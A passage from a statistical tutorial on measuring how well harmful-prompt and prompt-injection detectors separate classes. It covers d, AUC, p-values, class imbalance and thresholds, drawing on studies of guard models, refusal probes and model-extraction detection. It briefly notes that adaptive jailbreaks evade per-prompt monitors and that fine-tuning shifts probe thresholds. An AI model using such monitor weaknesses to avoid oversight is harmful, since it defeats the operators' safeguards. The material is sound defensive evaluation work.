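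Since z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1, both papers add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. With that correction, the ten scores give a d′ of 1.99 at the threshold of 0.65 and 1.65 at 0.35. If the equal-spread model held, the two values would differ only by chance.

### One detector, three values of d

When the spreads differ, d also depends on how many prompts of each class the researcher collected. Suppose harmful scores have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and benign scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25. (Normal curves with these values extend slightly past 0 and 1, so the example treats the scores as unbounded.) The gap between the means is 0.5 regardless of the class sizes.

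| Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Pooled variance | Pooled SD | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | (4,999 × 0.0025 + 49 × 0.0625)/5,048 = 0.0031 | 0.056 | 9.0 | 0.975 |
| equal | equal | (0.0025 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.0325 | 0.180 | 2.8 | 0.975 |
| 50 | 5,000 | (49 × 0.0025 + 4,999 × 0.0625)/5,048 = 0.0619 | 0.249 | 2.0 | 0.975 |

In the top row, harmful prompts have 99% of the weight, so the pooled standard deviation is close to theirs. In the bottom row, it is close to that of the benign prompts. A researcher could get any value of d between 2 and 10 by changing only the class ratio. AUC stays the same because the earlier formula for normal scores with unequal spreads doesn't include class sizes. *Why Hedges’ g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*, by Delacre, Lakens and colleagues, gives the general rule that d is too large when the bigger group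 has the smaller spread and too small when the bigger group has the larger spread.

The value of 9.0 is badly misleading. The conversion formula turns it into a prediction that a benign prompt outscores a harmful one in about one pair in ten billion, when the true figure is one in 40. The formula also implies that the detector catches almost every harmful prompt at an FPR of 1%, but that FPR requires a threshold of 0.98, which only about 5% of harmful prompts exceed.

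The other two values don't predict this either. A d of 2.8 implies a TPR of 67% at that FPR, and a d of 2.0 implies 38%. At a threshold of 0.78, the detector catches 99% of harmful prompts and flags 6% of benign ones, but at 0.98 it is nearly useless. A d′ computed from the two rates would be 3.9 at the lower threshold and 0.7 at the higher one, so no single distance can describe a detector like this.

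Published values of d can have the same problem. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) study why language models give wrong answers when the right one was within reach. For each question, they took the highest probability that the model gave to any single wording of the right answer. It averaged 0.26 in 128 cases where the model then began a wrong answer, and 0.78 in 840 comparable cases where it answered correctly. They report a d of 2.98 and a Welch t (a test statistic that does not assume equal spreads) of 47.6. If they used the usual pooled formula, d and t together imply standard deviations of about 0.10 for the failures and 0.18 for the correct answers. The larger group has the larger spread, which lowers d. Weighting the groups equally would have given about 3.5. The study's conclusion does not depend on this, since the difference had the same sign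 in all 18 models (the size of d ranged from 1.01 to 4.30). But comparing d between models would be unreliable if the models fail at different rates.

Prompt test sets are prone to this distortion because their class ratios vary widely. For example, adding more jailbreak rewrites to the Gemini study would move a pooled standard deviation towards the spread of the attack scores, even if the detector and the two distributions stayed the same.

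The choice of prompts also affects the spreads directly. In *Standardized Mean Differences*, Jung and Aloe (2025) give the example of two studies that both find a difference of 10 points, but have standard deviations of 2 and 1, so their effect sizes are 5 and 10. They warn that a convenience sample's spread can differ from the population's, and collections of test prompts are convenience samples. For instance, a detector will probably give similar scores to AdvBench's many near-identical requests, which makes the harmful spread small and d large.

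### Probabilities, log-odds and stray scores

Even with equal classes, Cohen's d depends on the scale of the scores. Many detectors can report either a probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). AUC, U and D are the same on both scales, but d can change a lot. For example, four harmful prompts might have log-odds of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and four benign ones −1, −3, −5 and −7.

| Scores | d | AUC |
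|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3.1 | 1 |
| The same scores as probabilities | 6.6 | 1 |
| Log-odds, with the highest score raised from 7 to 27 | 1.5 | 1 |

Converting to probabilities squeezes the three highest harmful scores between 0.95 and 1 and the three lowest benign scores between 0 and 0.05. The standard deviations shrink much more than the gap between the means, so d more than doubles. Someone who compared d for one detector's log-odds with d for another's probabilities could easily choose the worse detector.

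The last row shows the effect of an outlier. The detector now gives one harmful prompt a score of 27 instead of 7. This is not an error, yet d falls by half, because the outlier raises the pooled standard deviation even more than it raises the harmful mean. Logarithms of very small probabilities easily produce such values. On the probability scale the change would be negligible, because 7 and 27 both convert to nearly 1.

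Some detectors give almost every prompt a score near 0 or near 1. In the extreme case, the scores are exactly 0 or 1, and each class's standard deviation depends only on its error rate. Suppose the classes are the same size, and 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones score 1. Each class has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so d = 0.90/0.218 = 4.1. The conversion formulas turn this into an AUC of 0.998 and a TPR of 96% at 1% FPR. The real AUC is 0.95, and a single threshold can keep the FPR at or below 1% only by flagging nothing.

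Skew matters most for the false alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures prompts along two directions in a model's activations, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, in units of the standard deviation of 10,000 benign prompts. If benign scores were normal, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate would be +2.33 on both. It was +2.11 for harmfulness and +3.44 for refusal. The benign refusal scores evidently have a long upper tail. Requests that the model answered had refusal scores of +2.5 to +3.1, so a threshold of +2.33 would have flagged a typical one. The higher threshold also reduces detections. If harmful scores were normal, with the same standard deviation as the benign scores and a mean three standard deviations higher, a threshold of +3.44 would catch 33% of them instead of the 75% in the conversion table.

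### Other formulas and what they fix

Glass's delta divides the gap between the class means by the standard deviation of only one class, usually a control group. For detectors, the benign class is the natural choice, since operators often set the threshold based on the false alarm rate on benign prompts. In the example with three values of d, Glass's delta is 2.0 whatever the class ratio. Dividing by the harmful class's standard deviation would give 10, so a paper has to state which class it used. Delacre and colleagues object that which group is the control is not always obvious.

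Lakens recommends Glass's delta when the standard deviations differ substantially. However, a simulation study, *The accuracy of effect-size estimates under normals and contaminated normals in meta-analysis*, found it less accurate under unequal variances than Cohen's d and Hedges' g, a corrected version of d. This is probably partly because Glass's delta estimates the spread from one group alone. That hardly matters with 5,000 benign prompts, but with 50 the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%. The simulation is a weak argument for using the pooled formula in prompt testing, because the quantity that formula estimates can depend on the class ratio, however precise the estimate is.

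Delacre and colleagues prefer to divide by the square root of the unweighted average of the two class variances. In the example, this gives d = 2.8 at every class ratio. For normal scores, Φ(d/√2) then also gives the exact AUC, even if the spreads differ. But the average doesn't show which class has the larger spread, and the TPR at a low FPR depends on that.

Shieh's d, which Delacre and colleagues also review, allows for unequal variances but still depends on the relative sizes of the classes, because it divides each variance by that class's share of the sample. In the same example, it is 0.2 with 5,000 harmful and 50 benign prompts, 1.4 with classes of equal size, and 0.9 with 50 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts.

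Hedges' correction addresses a separate problem, which is that d tends to be too high in small samples. Multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of prompts, removes nearly all of this bias if the spreads are equal. For the ten scores the factor is 0.90, which lowers d from 1.88 to 1.70. For 5,050 prompts it is 0.9999, so d stays at 9.0. Reporting Hedges' g based on the pooled standard deviation therefore does not correct for class imbalance.

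Cliff's delta doesn't use means or standard deviations. It is the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. This equals 2 × AUC − 1, the accuracy ratio used by banks. In the imbalance example it is 0.95 at any class ratio. In *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve (or Mean Ridit)*, Smithson lists resistance to outliers among the advantages that researchers have claimed for AUC as an effect size, and Cliff's delta shares it. Like AUC, it can miss a difference in spread, and it can't exceed 1.

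Whichever version a paper uses, it should come with an interval. Jung and Aloe give the usual approximation for the sampling variance of d:

var(d) ≈ (m + n)/(mn) + d²/(2(m + n − 2))

For the ten scores, the variance of d is 0.64 and the standard error is 0.80. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.3 to 3.4, which is too wide to show much about how well the detector separates the classes.

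A confidence interval for d accounts only for sampling error. In the imbalance example, the formula gives an interval of 8.7 to 9.3 for 5,000 harmful and 50 benign prompts, and 1.7 to 2.3 when the counts are swapped. Both intervals are narrow, but they are far apart even though the detector is the same. The formula also assumes that the two classes have equal spreads. With only 50 widely scattered benign prompts, the benign mean is so uncertain that the standard error of the d of 9.0 is about 0.67, four times what the formula gives.

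Resampling does not need that assumption. Tsatsos, for example, drew 1,000 new test sets at random from the scored prompts, with replacement and separately for each collection, and reported the range of the middle 95% of the resulting AUCs. The same procedure works equally well for d, but it can't correct for a collection that is unlike real traffic.

### Where d is still useful

The best reason to keep d is that it continues to grow after AUC reaches its maximum. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, with normal scores of equal spread. At a d of 6, the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs is about 0.1 out of 10,000, so the measured AUC will usually be exactly 1. A detector with a d of 8 would get the same AUC, and D and Cliff's delta can't rank the two detectors either. Cohen's d shows that the second has more room between the classes, so its scores could drift further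 before errors appear. This doesn't prove that it will make fewer mistakes on new kinds of prompt, which may change the spreads as well as the means.

Comparing margins in this way makes sense only within one scoring scale. A researcher who trains the same type of probe on each layer of a model, and tests them all on the same prompts, can use d to see where the separation is widest, because the scale and the class ratio are the same for every layer. The spreads may still differ between layers, so the unweighted average of the variances is the safer denominator.

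Cohen's d is also convenient because anyone can compute it from a published table of means and standard deviations, while AUC requires the scores themselves. If a paper gives only Student's t, the statistic of the ordinary t-test, and the class sizes m and n, then d = t × √(1/m + 1/n). This formula works only if the test pools the variances. Applied to the t that Yeom and colleagues report, which comes from Welch's unpooled test, it gives 4.5, while they report 2.98. If a paper includes the number of prompts, the mean and the standard deviation for each class, readers can calculate whichever version of d they need.

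## What very small p-values show

Unlike AUC, D and Cohen's d, a p-value depends heavily on the number of prompts as well as on the separation. A p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ can come from an excellent detector or from a nearly useless one tested on very many prompts.

### What the two tests can reject

The Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests share the null hypothesis that harmful and benign scores come from the same distribution. If that were true, every way of assigning the labels "harmful" and "benign" to the scores would be equally likely, and both tests calculate their p-values on that basis.

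A Kolmogorov–Smirnov rejection shows that the two distributions differ somewhere, whether in average, spread or shape. The Mann–Whitney test does not reliably detect differences that leave AUC at 0.5, so researchers usually read its rejection only as evidence that AUC is not 0.5. Grendár objects that such a rejection can be spurious. If the spreads differ, the sample AUC can vary more than the test assumes, so the test rejects too often even when the true AUC is exactly 0.5. This is a problem for a p-value of 0.04 but hardly matters for one of 10⁻²⁶, because at a true AUC of 0.5 the variance is never more than about three times what the test assumes.

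The null hypothesis is rarely plausible for harmful and benign prompts, because the two classes usually come from different collections. Even prompt length would probably be distributed slightly differently in them, so with a large enough test set, a test would reject the null hypothesis for a score based only on length.

### Counting the orders of ten prompts

With few prompts, we can get exact p-values by counting. The running example has four harmful and six benign prompts, which can appear in 210 orders. The observed order is H H H B B H B B B B, which gives U = 22 and D = 0.75.

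Only four orders have a U of 22 or more:

- H H H H B B B B B B (U = 24)
- H H H B H B B B B B (U = 23)
- H H H B B H B B B B (U = 22)
- H H B H H B B B B B (U = 22)

Four more are equally extreme in the other direction, with benign prompts on top. The exact two-sided Mann–Whitney p-value is therefore 8/210, or 0.038. (The value of 0.019 given earlier for the averages counted one direction only.)

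For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, ten orders in each direction have a D of at least 0.75, so p = 20/210, or 0.095. Of the ten with harmful prompts on top, seven begin with three harmful prompts, and the fourth can be anywhere below them. In the other three, all four harmful prompts are among the top five, with one benign prompt in first, second or third place.

At the conventional cut-off of 0.05, the same scores are significant by one test but not by the other. Both tests are valid, but they rank the 210 orders differently by how extreme they are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test covers more kinds of difference but is usually less sensitive when one class is simply shifted above the other. A researcher should choose between the tests before seeing the results.

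### The same detector with more prompts

Counting becomes impractical for large test sets, so software mostly uses approximations. For Mann–Whitney, with m harmful and n benign prompts and no ties,

z = (AUC − ½) / √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)),

and the two-sided p-value is 2Φ(−|z|). For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, when p is small,

p ≈ 2 exp(−2D² × mn/(m + n)).

In both formulas, the class sizes multiply the effect of the separation. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.6, which corresponds to a d of 0.36 and a D of 0.14 under the normal model with equal spreads. If the measured AUC and D exactly match these values, the p-values are as follows.

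| Prompts per class | Mann–Whitney p | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.085 | 0.69 | 57% |
| 500 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 57% |
| 5,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 57% |

All three rows describe the same poor detector, which would catch about 2.5% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. With 5,000 prompts per class, even an AUC of 0.512 gives a p-value below 0.05.

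The exponents are also unreliable. In the last row, the two tests' p-values differ by a factor of 10²³ on the same data. Even a single test can give different p-values depending on how it is computed. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a study of simulated flies, gives the Mann–Whitney p-value for two groups of 20 in which every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. The usual normal approximation yields 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, while the exact test yields 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, more than 4,000 times smaller. Ranking detectors by p-value therefore makes little sense, especially if they come from different papers.

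### Five thousand harmful prompts and fifty benign ones

When the classes are unequal, the smaller one limits precision. Both formulas depend at least approximately on mn/(m + n). For 5,000 harmful and 50 benign prompts this is 49.5, the same as for two classes of 99 prompts each. Collecting another million harmful prompts would raise it only to about 50.

The p-value can still be tiny. An AUC of 0.95 gives z = 0.45/0.041 = 11.0 and a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻²⁸. This rules out chance, but the false positive rate, which often decides whether a detector is usable, is estimated from only 50 benign prompts.

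If the detector flags none of the 50 benign prompts at a threshold fixed in advance, its false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, or 58,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. At a true rate of f, the chance of no false alarms in 50 prompts is (1 − f)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% at f = 5.8%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to harmful outputs. If a model produces none in response to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its true rate is 0.57%. By the same calculation, a detector test with no false alarms needs 299 benign prompts to put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%.

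*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a small safety classifier that flagged none of 208 benign prompts written for AI agents. The paper's 95% interval for the false positive rate has an upper limit of 1.8%, but that limit applies only to prompts of the same kind. On the benign part of another collection, BeaverTails, the classifier's false positive rate was 44.6%.

### Rewordings are not new prompts

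Every formula so far assumes that the prompts are independent. Near-duplicates like those in AdvBench break this assumption, and so do rewordings and jailbreak wrappers of a single request, because each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces to Leslie Kish. With k versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between versions, the effective number of prompts is

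effective size = total / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Suppose a dataset has 520 requests in ten versions each, or 5,200 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same request. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 945. Adding more versions would barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 520/0.5 = 1,040.

The correction can change a conclusion. With 5,200 independent prompts in each class, an AUC of 0.523 gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If both classes instead consist of families of ten versions of one prompt, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, z shrinks by a factor of √5.5 and p rises to about 0.08. In the Gemini study described earlier, jailbreak rewrites expanded 918 attack prompts to about 18,000. At the same assumed correlation, those 18,000 would carry about as much information as 1,750 independent prompts.

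Even a low correlation within families matters if the families are large. In Kaur's example, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the total. But Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for zero events, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials. A model that includes the correlation directly is the better choice.

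A simple remedy is to average the scores for each request and run the test on the averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for prompts that were run two or three times. Without averaging, tripling every row of a data set would turn a z of 2.0 into 3.5 and a p-value of 0.046 into 0.0005, with no new information. Prosvirnin and colleagues similarly resample whole prompts because the words they count are strongly correlated within each prompt.

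A p-value can still be very small after related prompts are averaged. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cultural blind spots in safety evaluation for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on only 1,452 ideas for harm. It reports an average gap of 0.82 between paired scores. Averaging within 1,410 clusters of prompts gives a gap of 0.80 and a p-value of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹²⁶. The effect is clearly real but moderate in size, with a mean difference 0.67 times the standard deviation of the differences. About a quarter of the clusters show no gap or one in the opposite direction.

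When nobody has recorded which prompts belong together, they can be grouped by similarity of meaning. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this and finds that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent samples than prompts.

These corrections need enough groups to work. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, and puts the false rejection rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with only 11 to 20 groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has 20 items, with 84 generated answers each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard test gave p = 0.025, but resampling whole items gave 0.18. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because a few unstable resamples inflated the 0.18, and 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. That agreement is reasonable evidence for the direction, but 20 items are too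 few to trust either p-value.

The meaning of a p-value also depends on what is counted as a unit. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) test a tool that scores the safety of language models on eight Norwegian scenarios. They ran each model ten times in its normal version and ten times with its refusals removed, and counted each run as a unit. For two of the three model sizes, every normal run scored higher than every altered one, so AUC was 1.00.

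They report no p-value for this, but the exact Mann–Whitney test would give 2/184,756, or about 10⁻⁵. That test treats the runs as the units, and all twenty runs used the same eight scenarios. If the scenarios were the units, the strongest possible result would be the normal version scoring higher in all eight, and a sign test would then give 2/256, or about 0.008. Gautam and colleagues restrict their claims to a fixed set of scenarios, so reruns are a legitimate unit for those claims. Ten reruns can show that a difference on those eight scenarios is stable, but they provide no evidence about other scenarios.

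Papers often leave the unit of analysis unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a problem with 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. The 95% interval for the share of problem prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The report doesn't give enough information to work out the share of problem responses, which is closer to what users experience. None of the nine such documents from AI developers that Kaur reviewed gives the information needed to correct for dependence.

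### Choosing the layer, the feature or the sign

A p-value also assumes that the researcher chose the score before looking at the test data. Probes make this assumption easy to violate, because a language model has dozens of layers and each provides a candidate score.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which has any information about harm, and a test set has 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. If the layers' scores are independent, the chance that at least one layer gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, and the best layer's AUC averages about 0.58. Neighbouring layers produce similar scores, so both figures are lower in practice. Searching thousands of internal features raises them. The best of 10,000 useless, independent features would have an AUC of about 0.66 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁴.

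The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of candidates. If the best of 10,000 useless features has a p-value of 10⁻⁴, the correction raises it to about 1. It would raise a p-value of 10⁻²⁶ only to 10⁻²², so searching through features can't explain a result that extreme. The correction does not adjust the chosen feature's AUC, which remains somewhat too high.

The cleaner solution is to select on one set of prompts and test on another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) fits its probes on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, chooses the layer and threshold on another 100 of each, and tests on the remaining 320 AdvBench prompts and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

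Researchers also choose the sign of a score. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports an "effective AUROC", which is the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. This reverses any score that ranks benign prompts higher on the evaluation set, so the result is never below 0.5. For a useless score tested on 100 prompts per class, the effective AUROC averages about 0.53 and exceeds 0.58 in one test out of twenty.

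A two-sided p-value already allows for either direction, but the reported AUC does not. The rule also relies on information that isn't available when a detector is in use, because someone must decide which end of the scale means "harmful" before the labels are known.

In this study the rule does little to distort the results. The trained directions, whose AUC averages up to 0.982, got their sign from the training data. The reversal applies to baselines such as a random direction, which stayed below 0.78 even with it. If anything, it biases the comparison against the trained directions. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer using a separate set of 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts.

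### What a confidence interval adds

An interval shows the size of the separation and its uncertainty on the same scale. For the detector with an AUC of 0.6 and 5,000 prompts per class, the 95% interval is about 0.59 to 0.61. Readers can see from this interval, but not from the p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷, that the detector is weak and that more data won't change this.

The usual formula, which Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, starts by giving every prompt a share. For a harmful prompt, this is the share of benign prompts that it outscores. For a benign prompt, it is the share of harmful prompts that outscore it. Then

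var(AUC) ≈ s_H²/m + s_B²/n,

where s_H² and s_B² are the variances of these shares within each class. With 5,000 harmful and 50 benign prompts, the second term dominates. For an AUC of 0.95 under the equal-spread normal model, the standard error is about 0.014 and the interval is about 0.92 to 0.98.

In the running example, the harmful prompts' shares are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, and the benign prompts' shares are 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The variance is 0.0278/4 + 0.0167/6 = 0.0097, so the standard error is 0.099. The resulting interval is 0.72 to 1.11, although AUC can't exceed 1. The formula assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which isn't true with ten prompts and an AUC near its maximum.

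The bootstrap, the resampling procedure that Tsatsos used, does not assume a normal distribution. But it can only reuse the scores it has, and Tasche points out that this limits the number of different resamples. Five scores have 126 and six have 462, fewer than the 1,000 that statisticians generally recommend drawing. Tasche therefore expects the bootstrap to become less reliable when the smaller class has six or fewer members, or when scores are tied. An earlier study he discusses found that the normal and bootstrap intervals still agreed well when the smaller class had ten members and the AUC was not extreme.

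Neither the bootstrap nor DeLong's formula gives a useful confidence interval when the scores separate the two groups perfectly. If ten harmful prompts all outscore ten benign ones, the same is true in every resample, so the bootstrap interval is [1, 1]. DeLong's formula gives the same interval because every share is 1 and both variances are 0. Taken literally, this interval would mean that the detector never makes a mistake, which twenty prompts are too few to establish.

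Suppose a detector ranks 74% of harmful prompts above every benign prompt and the other 26% below every benign prompt, so its true AUC is 0.74. The chance that ten random harmful prompts all come from the first group is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Perfect separation of ten harmful prompts from ten benign ones is therefore compatible with an AUC as low as 0.74. The p-value of about 10⁻⁵ is correct, since chance is a poor explanation for the result, but the interval is useless.

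### Where a test is the right tool

In small samples, a large separation can easily arise by chance. With three harmful and three benign prompts, 2 of the 20 equally likely orderings under chance separate the groups perfectly, one in each direction, so an AUC of 1 has a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four of each, the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A researcher with only a few hard-to-get examples, such as real attacks found after an incident, should rule out chance before interpreting an AUC.

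A large p-value does not prove that a score is useless. The fly study also simulated how often the Mann–Whitney test detects a real shift with 20 values per group. The p-value fell below 0.05 in only 19% of samples when the true AUC was 0.6, and in 83% when it was 0.75.

Two-sample tests are also well suited to batch monitoring, which checks whether a whole stream of prompts differs from normal traffic. According to the abstract of *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, most defences inspect one prompt at a time, and attackers who keep adjusting a jailbreak can evade even the strongest of them. A large number of slightly unusual prompts may still be detectable as a group.

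Suppose a company compares each new batch of 1,500 scores with 10,000 from past traffic that contained no attacks. If a share r of the batch is attacks, the expected gap between the two cumulative curves is r times the detector's D, and the expected AUC between the batch and past traffic is ½ + r(A − ½), where A is the detector's AUC. Take a detector with a d of 2, which has an AUC of 0.92 and a D of 0.68. If 5% of the batch is attacks and the measured values match the expected ones, the Mann–Whitney p-value is about 0.008 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is about 0.10. At 10%, they are about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

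For this detector, counting the prompts flagged above a threshold is more sensitive than either test, because attack scores are concentrated at the top of the range and the tests compare scores across all of it. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 15 prompts in a normal batch and about 42 in the batch with 5% attacks, an increase that would almost never occur by chance.

Two-sample tests are more valuable when individual prompts look benign. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a model many ordinary-looking queries and uses the answers to train a copy. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a vector that represents its meaning and compare batches of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much more queries resemble others in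 their own batch than those in the other batch. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of this statistic between benign batches, so they need no examples of attacks.

| Attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The results are averages over fourteen pairings of attack and benign queries. The false alarm rate is well below the 5% that the threshold implies. This is probably because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 reference batches, whereas the threshold comes from single comparisons, which are noisier. At a million queries a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about two false alarms daily. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so someone still has to find the attacker's queries in it.

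The benign batches in this experiment came from the same sources as the reference traffic, but real traffic also changes for harmless reasons, such as exam season or a popular new app. With a million scores in each sample, the Mann–Whitney test would reject the null hypothesis at an AUC of 0.501, so almost any such change would trigger an alarm. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) therefore proposes a different null hypothesis, that the new sample is not substantially worse than the old one. With this null, a larger sample makes the test better at detecting harmful changes without making it flag every harmless one.

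## Benchmark studies: separation reported beside accuracy

AUC, D, Cohen's d and the p-values describe a detector's scores, while accuracy describes its decisions and so also depends on the threshold and the class ratio of the test set. Readers can't tell from a low accuracy alone whether the scores or the threshold are poor, or from a high AUC alone whether the detector makes good decisions at the threshold it comes with. Recent studies show that the two kinds of result can differ widely.

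### When flagging everything wins

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested four detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions an AI system has been given. Their test set has 41,981 attacks and 5,630 benign prompts. A program that flags every prompt would have 88% accuracy, but its AUC would be 0.5 because all its scores are tied.

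The paper gives each detector's AUC and its error rates at a threshold of 0.5, from which the accuracies follow.

| Detector | AUC | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 0.897 | 83% | 13% | 83% | 85% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 35% | 5% | 42% | 65% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.757 | 7% | 10% | 17% | 48% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.714 | 9% | 14% | 18% | 47% |
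| Flag everything | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 50% |

All four detectors are less accurate than flagging everything, although all four have a much better AUC.

Which detector is most accurate also depends on the class ratio. On this test set, the GPT-5.5 judge is twice as accurate as Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities. If only 1% of the prompts were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, Jev would be 95% accurate and the judge 87%, while a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The judge is more accurate than Jev only when attacks make up more than about 15% of the prompts. Neither detector's AUC would change with the ratio.

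AUC alone would also mislead here. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt Guard model flags a smaller share of the attacks than of the benign prompts, although its AUC of 0.757 suggests a mediocre but usable model. The threshold is partly the problem. By the inequality between AUC and D given earlier, an AUC of 0.757 requires a D of at least 0.30, so some other threshold must reach a balanced accuracy of at least 65%.

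Lan and colleagues also divided the log-odds of the Prompt Guard scores by a constant to make the scores better probabilities. This cut the larger model's log loss, a penalty for confident errors, from 5.06 to 1.10. The AUC stayed the same, and so did every decision at the 0.5 threshold, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and doesn't move.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, has the same weakness as accuracy when most of the prompts are harmful. It works out to

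F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so a detector gets no direct credit for passing benign prompts. If a share π of the prompts is harmful, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.02 when 1% are harmful, 0.67 at 50% and 0.985 at 97%.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers on 3,196 jailbreak prompts and 100 benign ones. Meta's PromptGuard reached an F1 of 0.984 even though it flagged all 100 benign prompts. Majhi and colleagues warn that F1 isn't sufficient on this set. Readers can calculate the other detectors' false positive rates from the reported precision and recall.

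| Detector | F1 | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.985 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| PromptGuard | 0.984 | over 99% | 100% | 50% |
| Mamba-130M | 0.981 | 97.5% | about 41% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.795 | 66.5% | about 22% | 72% |
| Random forest | 0.114 | 6% | 0% | 53% |

Mamba-130M, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned, clearly has the best balanced accuracy of these but ranks third by F1. The random forest has a very poor F1 score but slightly higher balanced accuracy than PromptGuard. With only 100 benign prompts, each FPR could easily be off by several points, but an error of that size would not explain PromptGuard's poor result.

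The problem is milder but still present in the same study's main test set, where 55% of the prompts are malicious. Flagging every prompt there would give an F1 of 0.71, and three of the six off-the-shelf guard models do about the same, scoring between 0.70 and 0.72.

One remedy is macro-F1, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses to choose thresholds. It averages the F1 values for the harmful and benign classes. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0 for the benign class, so its macro-F1 on the jailbreak set above would be 0.49.

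### When the scores move and the threshold stays

Accuracy can fall even when AUC stays the same. Suppose a model update lowers all ten scores in the running example by 0.3. Their order doesn't change, so AUC is still 0.917. But the highest score is now 0.6, so no prompt reaches the old threshold of 0.65, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 brings accuracy back to 90%.

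Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found something close to this in real models. They fine-tuned six open models on harmful requests with harmful answers. After 100 such examples, the models refused at most 6% of AdvBench requests, down from over 90%. The researchers wanted to know whether the models could still tell harmful prompts from benign ones internally.

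They trained a linear probe on each original model's activations, using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from a single collection. They then froze the probe, including its threshold, and applied it to the damaged model's activations on the same prompts. Six models, four depths per model and three training runs each gave 72 tests.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the frozen probe | 0.750 | 0.995 |
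| Accuracy at the old threshold | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy at a new threshold (four of the models) | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| AUC of a bag-of-words classifier | 0.834 | 0.846 |

In 49 of the 72 tests, accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or less, where guessing would give 0.50. Together with the AUCs, this shows that fine-tuning moved the scores but mostly preserved their ranking. Accuracy was lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). Without the AUCs, a reader would conclude that fine-tuning had wiped out most of the distinction between harmful and benign prompts. Anyone relying on the AUCs alone might leave the probe running with a threshold that no longer worked.

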